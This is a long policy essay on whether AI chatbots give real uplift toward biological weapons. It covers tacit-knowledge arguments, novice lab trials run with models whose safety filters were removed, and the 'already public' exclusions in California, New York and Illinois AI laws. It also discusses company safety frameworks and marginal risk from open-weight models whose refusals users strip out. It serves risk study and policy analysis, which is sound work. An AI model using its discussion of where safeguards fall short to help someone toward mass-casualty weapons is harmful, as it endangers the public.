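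In the case closest to a compilation, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and then a system for designing variants of them. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Anthropic worried because the atlas covered compounds that paralyze as well as compounds that relieve pain. Anthropic's filters let most of the work through because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was an expert working on new molecules. Toxin researchers were building databases long before chatbots existed, so he could presumably have made some version of the atlas without Claude. Anthropic did not estimate how long that would have taken him or whether the result would have been worse.

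## Whether information is what attackers lack

A third view holds that both arguments overestimate how much written information helps an attacker. Its supporters say that most people who wanted a biological weapon would fail for lack of skill, teamwork and suitable materials, which no arrangement of published facts supplies. If they are right, the already-public defense is roughly correct that repeating published facts adds little risk, but the reason is that facts were never the main obstacle, not that an attacker could have found them anyway.

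The best-known advocate of this view is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, from DNA synthesis to AI, to remove the need for expertise. She thinks they keep mistaking access to instructions for the ability to carry them out.

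### What instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge, or practical skill, is hard to put into words. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley remarks that biologists may say healthy cells look happy. But they can't easily tell a beginner what a happy cell looks like, and they often leave important habits out of what they write because they don't know which ones matter. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching somebody experienced and by failing under supervision.

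Some of this knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one person. A group that has worked together for years can do things that no member could do or fully explain alone, and it loses much of that ability when it breaks up. A procedure that works in one laboratory may also fail in another because the water, the equipment or the staff's experience is different, so even complete and accurate instructions need adapting.

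In his review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, published in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), Philip Egert repeats her point that one of the two disputed bird flu studies took ten years of preparation and four of research. An eight-page article could not convey everything the team had learned, which is a good reason to doubt that a stranger could repeat the work from the article alone. But the fourteen years are a poor guide to how long a skilled rival would need, because whoever repeats the work can skip the dead ends and so usually finishes much faster.

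Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, makes a related criticism of how governments assess threats. According to Eden and colleagues, Vogel argued in a 2013 book that analysts view biological weapons through a "technological frame", which gives weight to technical factors and leaves out the social conditions in which people learn to use them.

Experts can make this mistake about their own work. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former Soviet and American weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy. She then had them go through the job stage by stage. They kept thinking of something else the terrorists would need to know, and concluded that it would not be so easy. Repeatedly asking what else is necessary will bring up more obstacles, so the exercise doesn't measure how serious those obstacles are, but it suggests that a specialist's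 first impression is unreliable.

### Soviet instructions and Aum Shinrikyo's managers

The Soviet program came close to testing whether a perfect compilation would be enough. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The instructions came from people who knew what had worked, and the plant's staff did not have to search for anything. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the plant still took five years to achieve production. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the plant took three years of further testing.

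She told Hear This Idea that even leading Soviet virologists spent the first five years of another new institute learning weapons work, despite having experienced trainers. Veterans of the American program, which had started from nothing, thought it had taken them about two decades.

Bad management slowed the learning. In her introduction to the roundtable, Lynn Eden summarizes the book's account of how rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to focus on correct procedure and even to fake results.

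Aum Shinrikyo had similar troubles without a state behind it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a program, and that this holds back small terrorist groups as well as states. Egert lists the faults she found in covert programs, including leaders who chose people for loyalty over relevant expertise and ruled by fear, and says these were worse in Aum. The group also lost skills when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. (Its leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American talk about how easy such weapons were was a trick to lure terrorists into trying.)

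Sandbrink's explanation, that the group's lead scientist misunderstood a basic fact, may also be true. The two explanations may be connected, since people who fear their leaders are less likely to point out an error. But they lead to different expectations about AI, because a chatbot could have corrected the mistake but would not have made members less afraid of their leaders.

Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in the roundtable, admired the book but objected that it never defines success. He thought the anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town, yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. A program can evidently fall short of what an army wants and still be able to kill many people. Hymans also asked how such a badly run program had accomplished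 anything, and suggested that its size and disorder might have helped by letting scientists escape Moscow's control.

His first objection matters more here. The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions did not transfer the ability to produce a military weapon, but weaker evidence about a small group that would settle for much less.

### How much skill a guide can replace

SecureBio's scientists accept that tacit knowledge exists, but they think people use the term to treat very different skills as one high barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) sorts laboratory skills by how long a beginner takes to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Following a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, adapting one to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes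 years. The scientists believe the simplest kinds of misuse would need only basic skills, so they consider inexperience a weak defense.

They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international biology competition. Most of those students presumably had teachers, so the figures are better evidence that many people can learn with supervision than that they can learn alone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would hardly deny the first point, but the figures raise a different problem for her view. A skilled person who intends harm doesn't need a guide to basic technique, but may lack exactly the sort of information that a good compilation supplies.

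Unlike a book, a chatbot can also answer when the reader gets stuck. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner can't judge the answers, and that even correct advice does not confer skill, because it is only words. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means whatever nobody can put into words, no text could replace it, but how much of it a beginner needs would still be an open question. She accepts that scientists can put some of it into words when they work side by side. Presumably some of it is unwritten only because nobody has taken the trouble to write it down.

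*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) begins with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no formal scientific training and built a bomb with the help of information from the internet. His case shows that one determined person can learn demanding practical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, because living material is less predictable. It also doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

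### A trial with 153 novices

Examples from history can't settle how much a beginner would gain from better guidance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this question in a laboratory near Boston in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used can't reproduce by itself.

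The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that had only the internet. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could not ask anyone for technical help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

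The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, so the trial gave no sign that models helped people finish. The results for the separate tasks were more favorable to the models:

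| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The gain in growing cells narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner than the control group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, the ratio that would mean no effect. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a higher proportion of the AI group than of the control group reached the step.

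The result for growing cells is some evidence against the third view. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos can show techniques that text can't describe, so some of what people call tacit knowledge may already be public, though not in writing.

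### Too few successes to compare

So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the main comparison is much less informative than the trial's size of 153 people suggests. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people in the first group and 31 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

Four people with models succeeded, compared with five without, and one or two lucky people can change a result that close, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead, at 7.8%. If models doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people with models would be expected to finish, compared with five without. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect that effect only about 36% of the time. If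 models tripled the odds, the trial would detect the effect about 73% of the time.

Still, the trial is good evidence against a very large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the core success rate with models to the rate with only the internet runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true internet-only rate was 6.6%, the rate with models was probably between about 2% and 17%, far below the 40.4% in the team's plan.

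It was also below what most experts had predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was 12% without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Like the former weapons scientists, they seem to have forgotten how hard their work is for other people, although the group is too small to be sure.

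After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the respondents re-estimated the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems sensible, because the results make a large effect unlikely but don't show whether there is a modest effect or none.

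### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The low success rates alone don't show that participants lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records of the DNA task, in which people with models did slightly worse. Sixty people with models had started the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right materials. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped most of the others.

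But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 participants used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Slightly more than half of those who started were therefore following a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out. The models had often given them bad advice. Their first obstacle was information. A better plan would not necessarily have let 41% of them succeed, because people who choose good plans may also work more carefully. The result also lends some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that beginners would not recognize bad advice.

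Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They expect later trials to find more uplift.

### Ten employees at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier, far smaller laboratory trial. They asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory bench experience to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

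On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished the three-day task. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it, and tests confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap this large in its favor would still appear about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who was stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect or some of its mistakes.

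Romero-Severson and colleagues called the trial a pilot, too small for statistical conclusions. They recommended that future studies record where people go wrong and focus less on statistical significance. In preliminary sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

### Beginners and last year's models

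Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that trained users may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. Trained users also have less to learn before they become dangerous, so a model good enough to help novices finish the work would probably have been helping some experts for a while. A large effect in a trial with novices may therefore be a late warning.

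The case for studying beginners is that there are so many of them. If American institutions awarded 131,500 biology degrees every year, they would produce about 3.3 million graduates in 25 years, in a country of more than 300 million people. If one person in a million wanted to carry out an attack, regardless of education, about 300 of them would have no biology degree and about three would have one. The graduates would together pose as much risk as everyone else only if each were about 90 times as likely to succeed. That is plausible while an untrained person's chance is close to zero, but it would no longer hold if a tool gave untrained people even a small real chance. Active Site's volunteers fall between the two groups, since most were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects.

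In a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, agreed that studies of experts are essential but expected them to be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Even the trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models during it. A trial like this will almost always test older models than the ones people are using when its results come out.

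As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, or a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models. After learning the first result, the forecasters expected a success rate with models of only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But Parry and colleagues note that AI scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected.

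Most of the recent tests examine the models without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw data from routine experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Giving such a hint usually takes an expert, which supports the idea that trained users gain more from the models.

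Automation could make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the instruments. Turner thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need, but notes that people built this one, prepared its supplies and dealt with its breakdowns. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, as summarized by George Mason University (2024), that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. However, an attacker who could use someone else's automated laboratory would rely on its owner's expertise instead of his own.

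### Nobody in the trial had a compilation

Active Site's trial compared chatbots with web searches and found no significant difference. Neither group received a guide that an expert had checked and put in order, so the result can't show whether such a guide would have helped. The models were supposed to compile the information, but they often did it badly on the DNA task, so their failure is evidence about poor compilations.

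The 76 people in the control group could search the public web throughout 156 hours in the laboratory, and 71 of them did not complete the core tasks. That is strong evidence that people can have access to information without being able to use it. It gives the already-public defense some support, since repeating a few more facts would probably not have helped many of the 71 succeed. But a company that calls an answer harmless because it was already online can't assume that its users could have done as much without it.

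The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and neither group had to work in secret or join the separate tasks into one project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't think access to equipment and materials is the main obstacle, but she puts great weight on secrecy and on joining the stages together. The trial was harder in other ways, because a determined group would have longer than eight weeks and could ask people for help, and nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

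The third view also applies less to readers who already have skill. In the earlier calculation, a reliable set of facts added very little when the reader had a 2% chance of carrying out the project, and a great deal when the chance was 50%. Novices are probably near the low end of that range, but a trained team may not be. So the lack of measurable uplift among beginners doesn't show that a compilation would be safe in the hands of specialists, who were not in the trial.

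A repeat of Active Site's trial would test the compilation argument directly if it added a third group with the internet and a carefully checked guide to the same harmless tasks. If this group did no better than the control group, lack of skill would be the more likely obstacle. If it did much better, many of the people who followed a wrong plan in 2025 may have lacked only correct instructions.

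## Which baseline decides that something is already available

Almost every trial in the last two sections compared a model with the web as it stood that year. The same scores could have looked better or worse against a different baseline. Calling information "already available" means comparing it with another source, for a particular reader, on a particular date. Rules for AI differ in the source, reader and date they use, and some leave one of the three unspecified.

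### What California excludes

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon.

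The law makes an exception for information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The law uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data.

No foundation model counts as a source, however small it is and whoever made it, so a company can't excuse an answer by pointing to a rival's chatbot or to its own model from last year. But the law does not mention the reader, so a thesis on an obscure server may count as publicly accessible even if hardly anyone could find or understand it. The law also sets no date, so the baseline changes whenever somebody publishes something.

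The law leaves open whether a text still counts as a model's work after a person reposts it. Suppose a chatbot writes a guide and the user posts it on a forum. A company could argue that the forum is a source other than a foundation model, so the same answer is public from then on.

SB 53 doesn't forbid dangerous answers, and developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the exception still affects what the state learns. A developer has 15 days to report harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and harm from excluded information apparently would not have to be reported. A state department must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

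### Three invented answers

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a dangerous disease by copying one fact from a published paper. SB 53 almost certainly excludes that answer, even if the paper is hard to find.

The second answer is an ordered, plain-language summary of twenty papers that adds no new facts. Whether the law excludes it depends on what "information" refers to. If it refers to each statement separately, the exclusion covers them all, because every statement is public. If it refers to the summary as a whole, the company would need to find something similar that already exists, such as a review article.

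The word "form" favors the second reading. Facts scattered through twenty technical papers are not obviously in the same form as a single clear page, and legislators who cared only about the facts could have left the word out. But they may have included "substantially similar" only so that a company wouldn't lose the exclusion whenever its model paraphrased a source. The law doesn't define "form", and both readings seem reasonable.

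The third answer draws an inference that none of the twenty papers contains in any form, so the exclusion does not apply. The result resembles the second condition of the compilation clause in Obama's executive order, except that here a textbook outside the twenty papers could make the exclusion apply. The inference may still pose no catastrophic risk. To pose one, it would have to amount to expert-level help and create a material risk of mass harm, and most new inferences in biology would do neither.

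### The ordinary person and the substantial factor

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a tougher bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but it excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources.

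This wording specifies a reader, so it is much closer to counterfactual availability. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claimed that the bill exempted any publicly accessible information. A commenter objected that a developer could still have been liable if an ordinary person couldn't reasonably have obtained the information. A fact buried in a specialist archive might therefore count as already available under SB 53 but not under SB 1047.

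SB 1047's ordinary-person test suits worries about amateur attackers better than worries about experts. An answer that repeats something every virologist knows gives a virologist nothing new, but SB 1047 might not have excluded it, because an ordinary person would have struggled to find it.

SB 1047 was also more lenient about sources. It disregarded only "covered" models as sources of public information. At first, these were models that took enormous computing power and more than $100 million to train, along with their derivatives. An answer from a cheaper model could therefore have counted as publicly accessible. As cheaper models improved, the exclusion would have applied to more of what an expensive model could produce.

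New York began without any such exclusion. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, instead asked about causes. If a person used a model to do harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A company could have argued that a published fact was not a substantial factor, but it would have had to make that argument case by case. (The act did mention compilations elsewhere. It listed them among the things that can be trade secrets, provided that they are valuable because others can't readily work them out.)

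The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed that version in 2026 and replaced it with a text that contains California's exclusion word for word. The new text also dropped the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

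Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed its first chamber has the same exclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York, and summarizes the exclusion as covering information already publicly available. The summary omits "in a substantially similar form", the only words in the exclusion that might distinguish a compilation from its parts.

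The wordings give these results for the three invented answers:

| Answer | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copied fact | Excluded | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | No exclusion |
| Ordered summary of twenty papers | Unclear | Probably excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get the papers | No exclusion |
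| Inference no paper states | Not excluded | Not excluded, unless a smaller model had already given it | No exclusion |

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors with access to unredacted documents. The auditors may be the first outsiders to see how a company decides that a summary is similar enough to something already public.

### OpenAI's comparison with 2021

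Companies can hold themselves to a stricter test than the law does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats a model as having "High" biological capability if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It measures that help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI therefore can't rule out "High" capability just by showing that a new model is hardly better than the previous one.

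The framework also sets conditions for tracking a type of risk. One is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not cause the harm on the same scale, or for the same cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI. Since cost is part of the condition, a risk could in principle qualify even if the model only saved the attacker months of searching. SB 53's exclusion does not account for such a saving, unless the word "form" can be read to cover it.

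The 2021 baseline has practical problems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, objects that the threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million novices, that could mean 100 people or all million. Researchers also can't give a control group the web as it was in 2021. Zhang and colleagues came fairly close by telling their internet-only participants to avoid AI summaries, but search results now include pages that people wrote with chatbots, as well as papers and videos published since 2021.

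OpenAI's framework also uses other baselines. For AI that speeds up AI research, it compares the output of the company's researchers with their output in 2024. The baseline for safeguards can move. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, the general level of risk rises, and OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is.

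The same document therefore judges a model's capabilities against a fixed year, but sets OpenAI's safeguards partly by what competitors do. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because safeguards on one model protect less when a comparable model lacks them. But the last condition only requires OpenAI to be more protective than its least careful competitor, so if that competitor weakened its safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own further and still meet the condition.

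In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the public-access exclusion. An answer that quotes a 2025 paper might therefore count as help beyond the tools of 2021 under the Preparedness Framework, but as already public under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

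In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Cybersecurity concerns prompted the rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still assessed the model under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 update, so the 2021 comparison for biology apparently still applied.

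Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, measured the risk of catastrophic misuse against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. By 2025 its threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. Judging whether help is "significant" also requires a baseline, and the experts who rated Mythos Preview for Anthropic in 2026 still used a scale that began with textbooks and simple web searches.

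The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set its first threshold for biological and similar weapons at the point where a model's help would let attackers with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. That additional harm is nearly the same quantity as the added risk in the lock example, and just as hard to estimate.

### Marginal risk and open-weight models

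The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues for judging these models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search.

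Their framework has six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. The analyst then estimates the risk that would exist without open models, and the defenses already in place against it. Only after that does the analyst look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily people could defend against the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the assessment.

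Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and concluded that the research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. This doesn't show that the marginal risk was zero. Their criticism of the evidence was fair at the time, because the best-known exercise in biology, at MIT, had no comparison group without a chatbot. Later trials supply some of the missing evidence.

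The framework's steps on defenses improve on a test of public access. SB 53's exclusion would treat two equally novel answers alike, even if only one helped with something that hospitals and health agencies can easily stop.

However, closed models and web search are different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of beginners can complete some task with a search engine, 6% can with a closed chatbot that refuses most requests for help, and 15% could if the chatbot's developer switched the refusals off. Then someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, and users remove its refusals. The new model adds ten percentage points over the search engine, nine over the chatbot that customers actually use, and none over the chatbot without refusals. A developer who says that a new open model is "no more capable than existing models" is making the last comparison, which is the wrong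 one for judging what an attacker gains, because attackers did not have the chatbot without refusals.

### Ten small steps

Even an honest comparison can mislead if the baseline keeps changing. In the lock example, one clear page raised a beginner's chance of burgling a house for $5,000 from 2% to 12%, which added $500 to the expected loss. Suppose instead that ten publishers release one page each, in turn, and each page is slightly better than the last and raises his chance by one percentage point.

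Each publisher compares his page with the one already in circulation and finds an added risk of 0.01 × $5,000, or $50. If the rule allows up to $100, all ten may publish. Once they have, the beginner's chance is 12%, the same as if someone had released the single clear page, which the rule would have forbidden. If the baseline had been fixed before the first page, the third publisher would have exceeded the limit, because his page brings the total to $150.

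The same thing could happen with AI models, which companies now replace every few months, even if every company tested carefully. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual significance level, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group, compared with about 100 for a rise from 2% to 12%. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. Trials that compare each model only with the previous one may therefore find no significant difference every time, while a trial that compares the latest model with the original tools could find a large one.

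SB 53 prevents the simplest version of this problem by excluding foundation models as sources. But its baseline, unlike one set at a fixed year, still moves as people publish more, and it would move faster if reposted chatbot answers counted as ordinary publications.

### Blaming a model for risks that already exist

Developers can fairly object that the tenth publisher added only $50 of the $500, and that the beginner would still have an 11% chance without his page. Likewise, if people can already download a model that explains a procedure, a new model that explains it equally well changes very little. Refusing to answer would inconvenience doctors and students without stopping an attacker, who would use the other model. A fixed baseline also attributes to AI what others made public. If a journal published a useful result in 2025, a model that quotes it gives help that nobody could have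 had in 2021, even though the journal gives the same help.

Today's baseline is the correct one for measuring what a single release changes, because everything others have already released would still be available without it. A company that wants to know whether one more answer will do harm should use that baseline, adjusted for the particular reader.

Today's baseline is often lower than developers assume. A rival's closed model may refuse the same question, and its owner can later make it refuse more. An older open model may give worse advice, which mattered a good deal to the novices in Active Site's trial who chose the wrong materials. A new answer is redundant only if an existing source is equally good, equally easy to use and likely to stay available.

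The reply is also weaker when a company's baseline includes its own products. A publisher who wrote all ten pages could hardly defend the tenth by pointing to the other nine. A large AI company that compares each model with its predecessor is in much the same position. Ten separate publishers, by contrast, could each truthfully say they added very little, which is how Esvelt's tragedy of the commons works.

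A legislature deciding whether AI companies need safeguards has to consider what the companies have collectively added, so it has good reason to measure from a fixed year. It would then need to separate the companies' contribution from that of ordinary publications since that year, perhaps by giving a control group today's papers but no AI. A company deciding about a single release also needs to compare it with what is already available today. It could publish both figures, which for the tenth page would be $50 and $500.

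## Whether withholding compilations works

A company or journal can find that a text adds real risk over the right baseline and still be wrong to withhold it. Withholding it may not reduce the risk enough to justify the loss to doctors, researchers and everyone else.

Withholding a compilation can often gain only time. Suppose that publishing the clear page about the faulty lock costs a town's householders $10,000 a year in extra burglaries for the two years they take to change their locks, or $20,000 in total. If the author withholds the page and somebody else publishes one three years later, the householders still lose $20,000. The delay helps them only if someone uses it to replace the locks quietly.

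A restriction on a compilation can remove facts, withhold a useful arrangement of them, or limit who gets that arrangement. Removing facts is the least promising option when the compilation draws on published work, because readers can still find them in the original sources.

### A missing gene sequence

In 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. It came from a baby with botulism, and existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's gene sequence, which the scientists and editors planned to withhold until a treatment was available.

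But the omission also made the discovery harder to check, because other laboratories could not compare the gene with known ones and had to take much of the claim on trust. The main reason for secrecy was that there seemed to be no treatment. In 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it.

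Leaving out the sequence was reasonable given what the editors believed in 2013. If the first findings had been right, a short delay in checking them would have been a small drawback. The danger turned out to be much smaller than the editors feared, and withholding the sequence helped delay that discovery. Nobody can say exactly by how much, since a full check also required the bacterium, which few laboratories could obtain.

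Leaving out the sequence could work for a while because the sequence was new. Someone writing a review article rarely has that option. If she omits the hardest piece, a persistent reader may still find it in one of the papers she cites. She can leave out the citation too, as Esvelt did in his paragraph on public hazards, but then readers who want to check her work face the same difficulty as the laboratories that wanted to check type H.

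### RAND's review before release

A review during the research can catch a problem before copies circulate. Copies of the milk paper were already circulating by the time officials objected, so it was too late for PNAS to do this. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a review process for RAND's biosecurity center. It covers what researchers write and say, not the physical dangers of laboratory work.

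Before a project is approved, its lead researcher states whether it is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind, or amplify an existing one. If the answer is "no" and the center's leaders agree, the researcher can skip the rest of the form. If the answer is "yes" or "maybe", the researcher describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and the work's potential benefits. This usually takes less than half an hour.

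Once the project is under way, the team completes a longer form, within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint. The team rates likelihood and consequences on scales from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the ratings into one of four results:

| Risk group | What RAND recommends |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
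| High | Do the research, but share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The team fills out both forms again at the end of the project, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected. Leaders can ask a board of internal and outside experts for advice, but make the decision themselves and may depart from the grid.

The framework contains no exemption for information that is already public and no separate test for information combined from several sources. A compilation could still count as amplifying an existing hazard, and the longer form covers how novel and accessible the information is. Atanda and colleagues also reserve their strictest category for information that somebody could misuse with "no, or only minor, modification". A clear summary of twenty scattered papers might meet that description even if the papers themselves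 would need much more work. The framework can therefore handle compilations only if the researcher recognizes that arranging public facts may create a hazard. A researcher who accepts the already-public defense will answer "no" to the opening question, and a busy manager may well agree.

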